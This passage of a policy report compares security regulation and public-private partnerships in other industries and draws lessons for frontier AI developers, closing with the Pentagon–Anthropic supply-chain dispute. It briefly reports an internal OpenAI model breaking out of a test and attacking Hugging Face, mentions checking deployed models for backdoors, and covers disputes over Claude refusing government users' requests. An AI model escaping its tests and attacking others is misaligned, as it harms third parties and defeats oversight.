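An industry council runs the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) for card companies, banks and merchants. The standard uses automated scans to look for weaknesses in companies' networks. Sazzadur Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners in 2020 and found that some failed to reliably detect known vulnerabilities, a result cited by Mitch and colleagues. Although the regime had independent checks, nobody had checked the scanners well enough, so companies with serious weaknesses could receive a certificate.

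### Which failures would recur with AI companies?

These failures had four main causes.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Would it recur with frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| No power to compel | The grid before 2005, chemical plants since 2023 | Yes, under a voluntary scheme or a law that lapses |
| No reliable independent checks | Defence contractors, health care in its early years, payment cards | Yes, and it would be harder to notice |
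| Too few staff | Health care, cloud services, assessors for defence contractors | Numbers should be manageable, but skills may be scarce |
| Outdated rules | Chemical plants, parts of the grid standards | Yes, and sooner |

The shortage of staff should be the easiest problem to avoid. Health care had 60 investigators at its lowest point, which would be six per company if there were ten frontier developers. A regulator could still overload itself by covering too many companies. Its investigators would also need to understand AI systems and state espionage, and the developers would compete to hire anyone who did. A government can also quickly lose expertise that took years to build, as happened at CISA.

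Compliance costs would also matter less in AI. A bill of $594,000 could ruin a small machine shop, but it is about 0.3% of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. Meeting SL4 or SL5 would cost far more than $594,000, and a start-up with a dangerous model could still struggle. But politicians would probably hear less about small businesses and more about losing to China. The Pentagon suspended CMMC partly to buy technology faster, and the same argument could easily be made about AI.

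Money would not solve the problem of companies judging their own security. A frontier developer is unlikely to lack multifactor authentication, so an audit would probably find fewer elementary failures than the Pentagon's did. But the developer would have to judge whether it can keep out a foreign intelligence service, and its staff may honestly overestimate their defences because they have never seen such an attack. The faulty card scanners missed even known weaknesses, and a state attacker would also use secret ones.

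AI security rules would also go out of date faster. The chemical guidance became stale over a decade even though chemical plants change slowly, and a frontier developer can change its training methods and network in months. A regulator overseeing only a few companies could revise its guidance every year, but someone has to require and fund those revisions, which apparently did not happen with CFATS.

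Regulators need legal power to enforce security rules, and they can lose it. Before 2005, NERC resembled the voluntary consortium that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI, except that one utility's failure could black out its neighbours, which gave them a direct interest in its security. AI developers are less tightly connected, so a consortium would probably have less influence over them. Mandatory rules can also lapse, as the chemical programme's did when one senator objected and Congress had a busy schedule. Congress could protect an AI law by leaving out an expiry date, or by keeping existing duties in force until it votes to end them.

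These precedents provide little evidence about state attackers. Health and card rules mainly protect personal data from criminals, and CFATS was about terrorists. The closest match is CMMC's Level 3, under which government assessors would examine contractors that face sophisticated attackers. The Pentagon planned to introduce those reviews in November 2027 but suspended them along with the rest of the timetable, so the American evidence that would be most useful to AI regulators does not exist yet.

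### What the audits cannot tell us

Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security because of a gap in public data. Audits cannot fill that gap. Auditors count missing safeguards and unfilled jobs, which are reasonable warning signs, but a skilled spy may still steal secrets from a company that has fixed all of them, and some companies that fail audits may never be attacked.

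Health care has more public data on breaches than most industries, because the government lists every breach that affects more than 500 people. Breaches have risen, but even with this data, the rise does not show that HIPAA failed. Hospitals moved their records onto computers over the same period, which gave thieves much more to steal, and nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without the law.

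By June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the end of CFATS affected security. Researchers might have compared the roughly 3,200 facilities that lost their security rules on the same day with the more than 40,000 that had never been under them, though imperfectly, because the regulated facilities were the more dangerous ones. But when GAO asked for the old inspection data, CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. GAO relied instead on interviews with officials, industry bodies and six companies, and it warns that the companies' views may not represent the whole industry.

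Rare disasters are hard to learn from, even with good records. Suppose that, without any rules, terrorists would successfully attack a chemical plant once every 20 years on average. With a useless programme, there would still be a 45% chance of no attack in the 16 years CFATS lasted. With a programme that halved the risk, the chance would be 67%. The absence of attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that the rules worked.

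The choice of cases also limits the lessons. Mitch and colleagues looked mainly at American regimes, each with its own goals and political compromises, and they warn against copying any one regime as a best practice. Audits may also make regulation look worse than it is, since auditors often go where they expect trouble and successes attract less attention.

An AI regulator could collect better evidence from the beginning by having government red teams attack each developer before the rules take effect and every year afterward, and recording how far they got and how long they went unnoticed. There are too few companies for the findings ever to be statistically strong, and most of the results would have to stay secret. But the tests would measure resistance to attack directly, which none of the audits described here did.

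## What happened when other industries and governments shared the work?

The Pentagon told its contractors what to protect and left most of them to find the money and knowledge themselves. In five other cases, governments and companies shared more of the work. Only two, in telecommunications and cyber threats, were mainly about security, but all five show who paid, who decided, and what the companies did when the arrangement became inconvenient.

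| Case | Who paid | What government contributed | What companies contributed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH (US semiconductor research, from 1987) | Government and members, about half each until 1996 | Money, oversight, some staff and laboratory expertise | Money, most of the technical staff, the research plan | The member companies |
| Operation Warp Speed (US COVID-19 vaccines, from 2020) | Mainly government | Money, advance orders, help with supplies and construction | Vaccine designs, trials, factories | Government chose which vaccines to back, and a regulator authorised them |
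| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US, from 1979) | Electricity companies | A regulator that could close plants | Inspectors, standards, operating experience | The companies, through the institute |
| Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (UK, from 2010) | Huawei | Oversight, vetting of staff, technical guidance | Source code, equipment, staff | A government-led board oversaw the centre, but Huawei controlled its products |
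| Automated Indicator Sharing (US, from 2016) | Government | The system and some of the data | The rest of the data | Government |

### SEMATECH: chipmakers in charge

In 1985, Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest semiconductor producer, and the Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips for its weapons. Fourteen American companies, including Intel and IBM, joined a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve their chip manufacturing. The federal government planned to contribute $100 million a year for five years, and the members paid at least half of the annual budget.

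GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review of those five years, credited much of the consortium's success to the companies' control over it. The companies supplied about 60% of the technical staff, usually on two-year assignments, and their senior executives chose the priorities and followed up on late projects. Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, attended board meetings but was not a member.

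DARPA still had some influence because it controlled the federal money. It doubted the companies' first plan. Before paying in May 1988, it made them promise a detailed operating plan and at least 20% of the budget for outside research. Its doubts were justified. The companies had intended to spend more than 80% of the budget internally, largely on building and using their own experimental factory. In 1989, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. SEMATECH shifted money to the suppliers, and by 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. GAO thought that studying the suppliers carefully at the start might have led to a cheaper factory.

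By 1992, SEMATECH was on schedule to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. This was an achievement, but it fell short of the original goal of world leadership in manufacturing. Japanese companies still had lower costs because more of their chips came out without defects.

American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, and economists disagree about how much SEMATECH helped. GAO's July 1992 review, *Federal Research*, called SEMATECH's share of the credit unclear. A 1986 U.S. trade agreement with Japan and Intel's move from memory chips to more profitable processors may also have helped.

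In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of the members' behavior. The members' research spending should have risen if they were committing themselves to research that also helped other firms, and fallen if they were sharing results to avoid duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow found that spending fell slightly, and argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy because companies gain from it anyway.

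In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of these results. Only six of the 71 companies in the sample had been SEMATECH members, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data, they still estimated somewhat lower spending by members, but the estimates were very imprecise. They also rejected the inference about subsidies, because companies that share can afford research that nobody would otherwise do.

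Their argument is easy to apply to security hardware. Suppose that two AI developers each want a tamper-resistant chip. The basic research costs $90 million, adapting the result to one company's systems costs another $40 million, and the chip is worth $100 million to each company. Neither would pay $130 million to develop it alone. If they split the basic research, each pays $85 million and both go ahead, without a subsidy. If the chip were worth only $80 million to each, they would need help. A government that paid half of the basic research would cut each company's bill to $62.5 million, and the two would again go ahead. (These numbers are invented.)

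Such a consortium needs binding commitments. In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, a joint venture does the most effective research when its members agree on their contributions, and the least when each decides for itself and can rely on the others. SEMATECH's members committed to a common budget, but companies outside it may have benefited too. One study found that the share prices of some non-members also rose after SEMATECH's technical announcements.

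The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members contributed more after the federal subsidy ended by mutual agreement in 1996. This shows that the companies valued the work, but it does not show what taxpayers got for their money. GAO had complained in 1992 that nobody had set criteria for ending the subsidy. SEMATECH's own officials had suggested continuing it until one of the largest members withdrew for lack of benefits.

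AI developers could copy much of this design for research on secure chips. Chipmakers learned through SEMATECH that they were guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems, and AI security teams might find the same. A consortium could also give the industry a common plan. SEMATECH encouraged chipmakers to develop a shared technology roadmap, which CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* recommends as a model for newer semiconductor programmes.

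However, better manufacturing made SEMATECH's members more competitive, while protection against a foreign intelligence service brings in much less revenue. AI developers might therefore leave when the public money stopped. An AI consortium would also have to admit small developers with dangerous models. SEMATECH charged at least $1 million a year, and most of the ten non-members GAO interviewed said they stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford it.

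### Operation Warp Speed: paying before the results were in

In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It was formally a partnership between the health and defence departments, which worked with vaccine companies through contracts. By the end of 2020, the departments had committed about $13 billion, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

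Under Warp Speed, the government funded six vaccines based on three different technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme. It also took on much of the financial risk of manufacturing. A company normally waits for good trial results before starting large-scale production, because an ineffective vaccine is worthless. In this programme, companies began production during the trials, and in some cases the government would bear the loss if the vaccine failed.

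The government helped partly by using powers that companies lack. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. One factory was then waiting four to 12 weeks for materials that had once shipped within a week. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the programme asked for 16 Defense Department staff to fill in as quality inspectors. The companies designed the vaccines, ran the trials and made the doses, and the Food and Drug Administration kept its power to reject a vaccine.

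Two vaccines had shown about 95% efficacy, and the first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020. No new vaccine had reached the public so quickly before. Production was slower, and by the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to deliver by the end of March. Supply later caught up, and GAO credited the programme's successor with making enough vaccine available for every eligible person in the country.

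It is harder to say how much of this was due to Warp Speed. The first trials had begun by March 2020, two months before the programme existed, and some companies could draw on earlier data from vaccines that used the same technology. Moderna received nearly $1 billion of federal money for development. Pfizer took none from Warp Speed, although its partner BioNTech had a German government grant. Pfizer instead signed a $1.95 billion contract to supply 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded. The two vaccines were authorised within a week of each other, so a guaranteed buyer may have mattered as much as direct funding, at least for a company as rich as Pfizer.

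This is encouraging for proposals to buy computing services from the first developers to reach SL5. A government could also back several designs for secure hardware at once, and use its legal powers to get scarce components for secure data centres. The sums are similar too, if Nevo's estimate for SL5 data centres is right.

But the vaccine programme had two advantages that AI security lacks. A large trial can show within months whether a vaccine works, so the government knew what it was buying. A purchase contract for "SL5" would need some other agreed way to decide whether the seller had delivered it, because no trial can show that a data centre would withstand attacks by the most capable states. The emergency was also visible to everyone, whereas a government would have to pay for SL5 before any comparable disaster.

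The organisation behind Warp Speed did not last long either. In April 2021, the two departments agreed to transfer its remaining work to the health department. GAO later found that the group's plans to review what it had learned did not include collecting information from outside stakeholders.

### Nuclear peer review: experts with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO and funds it through dues.

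INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and give the plant a rating. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it reveals them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

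The government contributes no money or inspectors to these reviews. Its main contribution is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant, so INPO is closer to self-regulation backed by a regulator than to a full partnership. The regulator has also relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes, which spares it some work.

Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows why the regulator was necessary. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little about the problems. In March 1987, the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money. INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

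American nuclear plants became far more reliable after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and selling plants to larger specialist operators had raised output by about 10%. INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

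Rees's title refers to the companies' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. AI developers have a weaker version of this incentive. If terrorists used a stolen model to make a biological weapon, governments might well restrict every developer. But the theft of one developer's model does not by itself threaten the others, and may weaken their competitor.

Competition also makes peer review harder. In INPO's early years, most nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies, which lost nothing by explaining their methods to each other. An engineer from one frontier developer who inspected another would see secrets worth billions. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors who did not work for a competitor. Developers could still pay for it and share lessons from incidents, but Peach Bottom suggests it would also need a regulator that could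 halt a developer's work.

### Huawei's evaluation centre: finding flaws without fixing them

British telephone companies began installing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the 2000s, and the British government worried that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) near Oxford under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearances and examined the company's equipment and source code.

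The arrangement had an obvious conflict of interest. In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei employees were judging Huawei's products, and wanted staff from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to do it instead. The government left the work to Huawei employees, partly to preserve their access to the company's code and engineers, but gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff. In 2014, it also created an oversight board, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Outside auditors checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

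The centre was good at finding problems. In 2018, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control, and in 2019 it reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss it in another. The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

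Getting Huawei to fix the problems was much harder. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board reported in 2019 that Huawei had made no material progress on the issues raised the year before. A huge engineering operation in China produced the code for customers worldwide, and the British centre had no authority over it.

In July 2020, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered telephone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, not the centre's findings. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British officials doubted that they could assess the replacements. It is therefore hard to call HCSEC a clear success or failure. It gave ministers much better information than they would otherwise have had, but it did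 not make the equipment trustworthy.

HCSEC's method is useful for AI security, even though HCSEC protected Britain from a supplier it distrusted and AI security protects a developer from thieves and saboteurs. A frontier developer could pay for a permanent evaluation centre on its premises, with cleared staff whom the government helps to choose. This would spare taxpayers the cost and let inspectors learn the company's systems in depth. Like HCSEC, the inspectors would face the problem of checking that the software or model they had examined was the one in use, which matters for detecting backdoors. The government would also need a way to make the developer act on the findings. Britain could eventually exclude Huawei, but it would find it much harder to give up a leading AI model that its own agencies relied on.

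### Automated Indicator Sharing: a free service that lost its users

When a company detects an attack, it can record technical signs of it, called indicators, such as the address of a malicious server. Other companies can use these indicators to block the same attacker. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage this exchange. In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary system that passes indicators between computers in real time. CISA spends about $1 million a month to run it.

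The number of participants in CISA's automated system for sharing cyber threat information peaked at 304 in 2020. The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that the number fell by 65%, to 105 in 2024. The system now costs more than $100,000 a year per participant.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal participants | 52 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
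| Other participants | 252 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
| All participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The volume of data depended on a few large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants, so the volume could collapse again if the company leaves.

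The inspectors blamed inadequate outreach. CISA had not done enough to recruit participants or reduce its reliance on the largest ones, and had not finished the recruitment strategy they recommended in 2024. Poor outreach is probably only part of the explanation. DHS OIG (2022) found that the quality of the information improved little in 2019 and 2020, even as participation grew. Even with better outreach, companies have little reason to stay in a system that sends them millions of indicators they can't use.

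Users' views of the system are hard to establish. The inspectors asked 135 participants for feedback and received ten replies, all from private organisations. The participants they interviewed found the system useful, but organisations that had lost interest were presumably less likely to answer.

The cyber threat-sharing law gave organisations outside the federal government a readily available way to share cyber threat information, which GAO says they previously lacked. Its legal protection for companies covers even antitrust claims, but the latest of its short extensions runs only until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

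Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who also blocked quick renewal of the chemical security programme, will support a long-term extension of the law only if it limits government pressure on social media companies. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing so far, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He also wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

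AIS is a poor model for warning AI developers about foreign spies. It sends large amounts of unclassified data to anyone who signs up, while the few frontier developers need a small number of specific warnings, some based on classified information. A smaller system would depend even more on each member, so losing one developer could badly damage it. But an agency could call a few security chiefs to ask whether the last warning helped, which would have been much harder with AIS's 304 participants.

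### Does it matter who built the technology?

Gekker and colleagues base their warning about older partnerships on the idea that a government can build in security more easily when it develops the technology itself. The clearest example of such a partnership is the American nuclear weapons programme, in which companies and universities ran laboratories and factories that the government owned and kept secret from the beginning. Even there, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, so early government control did not guarantee security.

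In all five cases, the government was not the main developer of the technology that companies were trying to improve or protect. Partnerships had mixed results under these conditions, and the cases can't show whether partnerships work better when the government is the main developer.

SEMATECH is the clearest exception to the warning. Private companies owned the technology and ran the consortium, and they valued the results enough to pay for them without a subsidy. INPO is a partial exception. American power reactors grew out of government research, and INPO's first president had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine, but private companies owned the plants and had run them for years before INPO existed. Plant operations still improved, under a regulator that could close the plants. Warp Speed also worked with private companies' products, although public money had paid for some of the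 underlying science and the companies needed the government's approval to sell the vaccines.

HCSEC fits the warning best, because Huawei had written its software before British inspectors saw it, and the inspectors could not fix its engineers' poor work from outside. AIS offers a different lesson, that building the technology does not help a government much if companies get too little from taking part. The government designed AIS itself, including its security and privacy rules, and most of the participants still left.

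The companies' incentives seem to explain these results better than who built the technology. Chipmakers wanted better factories, vaccine companies wanted sales, and nuclear operators wanted to keep their plants open. Huawei had a reason to cooperate with Britain, but perhaps not a strong enough one to rebuild products it sold worldwide. AIS participants could leave without penalty. Five well-known cases cannot prove this pattern, and SEMATECH and Warp Speed are famous partly because people think they succeeded. But if the pattern holds, a frontier developer will do its share of the work when the government offers something valuable, such as a large contract, or can stop the developer from operating.

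The warning still matters for software. Frontier developers already have enormous codebases that nobody designed to withstand state attackers, so a government that gets involved now is in much the same position as the inspectors at HCSEC. The warning matters less for buildings and chips, because developers keep replacing them. A government that missed the chance to build security into today's data centres can still negotiate over the security of future ones.

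## What can go wrong in a partnership?

A government that wants a say in how a developer builds its next data centre needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer may come to need the government's money, intelligence and contracts. Some risks of partnership arise because one side depends too much on the other, and some because either side can leave the partnership. Safeguards against one of these kinds of risk often make the other worse.

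### Officials who need the companies they judge

Regulatory capture happens when an agency that should protect the public starts to protect the industry it oversees. It happens under compliance regimes too, but partnership adds a cause, because the agency's work depends on the companies. An official who has spent years persuading a developer to share its incident reports may hesitate to criticise the developer publicly and risk losing the reports. Britain left the inspection of Huawei's equipment to Huawei employees partly for a similar reason.

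The usual remedy is to have one agency help an industry and another regulate it. The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote American nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress voted to split the commission and give regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI policy could repeat the mistake. Mitch and colleagues mention CAISI as a candidate for the single agency that would work with developers on security, but their SAFE-AI regime would also make CAISI a regulator. A government that adopted both ideas would have the same agency asking developers for favours and fining them. Separating the jobs would require two sets of specialists, and specialists are scarce.

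Separate agencies do less to address the dependence of top government officials on AI developers. In *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, Leicht argues that the US government has to keep the leading developers in business or lose its strategic edge and its stock market rally. So even if an inspector is independent of a developer, the politicians who would have to approve a shutdown may not be.

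### Public money for private assets

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. In the earlier example, the company spent $100 million on security and accepted a 20% risk of a breach. If the government promised to cover half the company's loss from a breach, the company's best budget would drop to about $41 million, and the risk would rise to 28%.

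Governments are unlikely to make such a promise in writing, but a developer may assume that the state would rescue a company it considers vital, and that assumption has the same effect. A developer that expects a subsidy for secure buildings also has a reason to delay paying for them itself.

The best way for a government to avoid subsidising companies unnecessarily is to pay only for security work they would not do alone. Developers can probably afford SL4, so it could require them to reach that level at their own expense before funding SL5. The government could also ask for something in return, such as reserved computing capacity in the secure data centre.

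Some people will object that shareholders keep the profits from a model that taxpayers protect. This is a fair complaint about who gains, but a weak reason to leave the model unprotected. Police also protect banks, and the public benefits when they catch robbers, as long as the banks still buy their own vaults.

### Secrecy

Intelligence agencies need secrecy, but it also hides mistakes. Leicht describes how it can reinforce itself. Once officials classify the important information, agencies can argue that only they know enough to oversee AI, and outsiders cannot test that argument because the evidence is secret too. He writes that the government already plans to classify its designations of frontier models.

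He contrasts this with what happened after an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the investigation. Many people who worry about AI safety would have less trust in an answer from an intelligence agency with little experience of such systems, and they might never see that answer.

Leicht suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who work on joint projects between developers and the government. He also mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as an example to follow. The board can demand evidence after an accident but does not regulate anyone, so it has less reason to defend earlier decisions. In a similar body for AI, investigators with security clearances could read the secret material and then publish a summary. Its weakness is that somebody has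 to report the incident first, since copying a model leaves no visible damage.

### Small companies and rivals that cooperate

Large developers can more easily spare the lawyers and cleared employees that a partnership requires. They can also shape its standards to fit how they already work. According to Leicht, Anthropic could release its Fable 5 model only after satisfying the administration that classifiers, which are programs that screen user requests, would make the model refuse dangerous ones. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights can't offer that assurance, because users can train such guardrails away. If officials came to treat classifiers as the normal proof of safety, they would unintentionally shut out open developers.

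A partnership can reduce the disadvantage by basing fees on revenue and sharing warnings with developers that have not joined. Some of the disadvantage will remain, because the state's best red teams and counterintelligence officers have time for only a few companies.

Rivals that work together also must not break competition law, which in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing warnings about attackers is unlikely to be a problem, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Joint research is also fairly safe. Under a 1984 law, passed three years before SEMATECH began, courts weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. If the venture has notified the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only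 actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

An agreement to hold back new models until every developer reaches SL4 would be much riskier. It might improve security, but customers would get fewer products and wait longer for them, and a court could see it as a cartel. Anthropic's promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations where competitors do the same is probably safer, as long as each company decides for itself based on what the others publish. If the companies' executives negotiated the terms, the promise would start to look like an agreement.

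The simplest way to avoid antitrust problems is for the government to impose the requirement, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with one another. Alternatively, the government can use the Defense Production Act to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials did this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. They would have to supervise any agreement among AI companies closely, since companies discussing when to release a model safely could easily start discussing prices.

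### Partners who walk away

Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing were free to leave, and most did within four years. A frontier developer might leave a partnership too if security work delayed an important model. A contract could require the company to give notice before leaving and to keep protecting secrets and reporting breaches afterward. A regulator could also apply the same basic requirements to members and non-members, so that a company would gain less by leaving.

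Governments also leave partnerships, as Congress did when it let the chemical security programme expire. Even a signed contract gives limited protection, because American government contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay only for the work done and the costs of closing down. If the government cancelled, a developer that had redesigned a data centre around state guards and networks might have to run it without them.

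A government can abandon a partnership even without an election. The Trump administration signed a large AI agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and seven months later the President ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout this time, the military's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could select and attack targets by itself.

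In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended one by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and the other by arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that no supplier should limit the military more than the law does.

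At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Or he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

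Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump issued his order to the agencies, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal on the contract.

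The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
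| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The government's case relied on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Media reports connected this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

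Anthropic replied that once the military has a model, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it argued mainly that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin noted that the memo cited the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. She also doubted that officials truly feared sabotage, because they were still discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. In April, news outlets reported that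 the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin rejected only a claim that the President had exceeded his powers and some claims against particular agencies. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so that designation stayed in force after Lin's ruling. On 3 September, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

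In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority interpreted the 2018 law broadly. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The majority considered this manipulation. Bot Mutiny reports that the judges said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not think Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models settled the matter, because the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic trains those too.

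The two courts gave different weight to the refusals. Lin examined one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the evidence suggested malice or even carelessness.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and that the majority had extended it to a supplier that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling will make contractors less certain which terms they can safely set.

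Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required. The majority had already decided that any such error was harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

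On 20 November, the full court had not yet decided whether to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it would probably agree to, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

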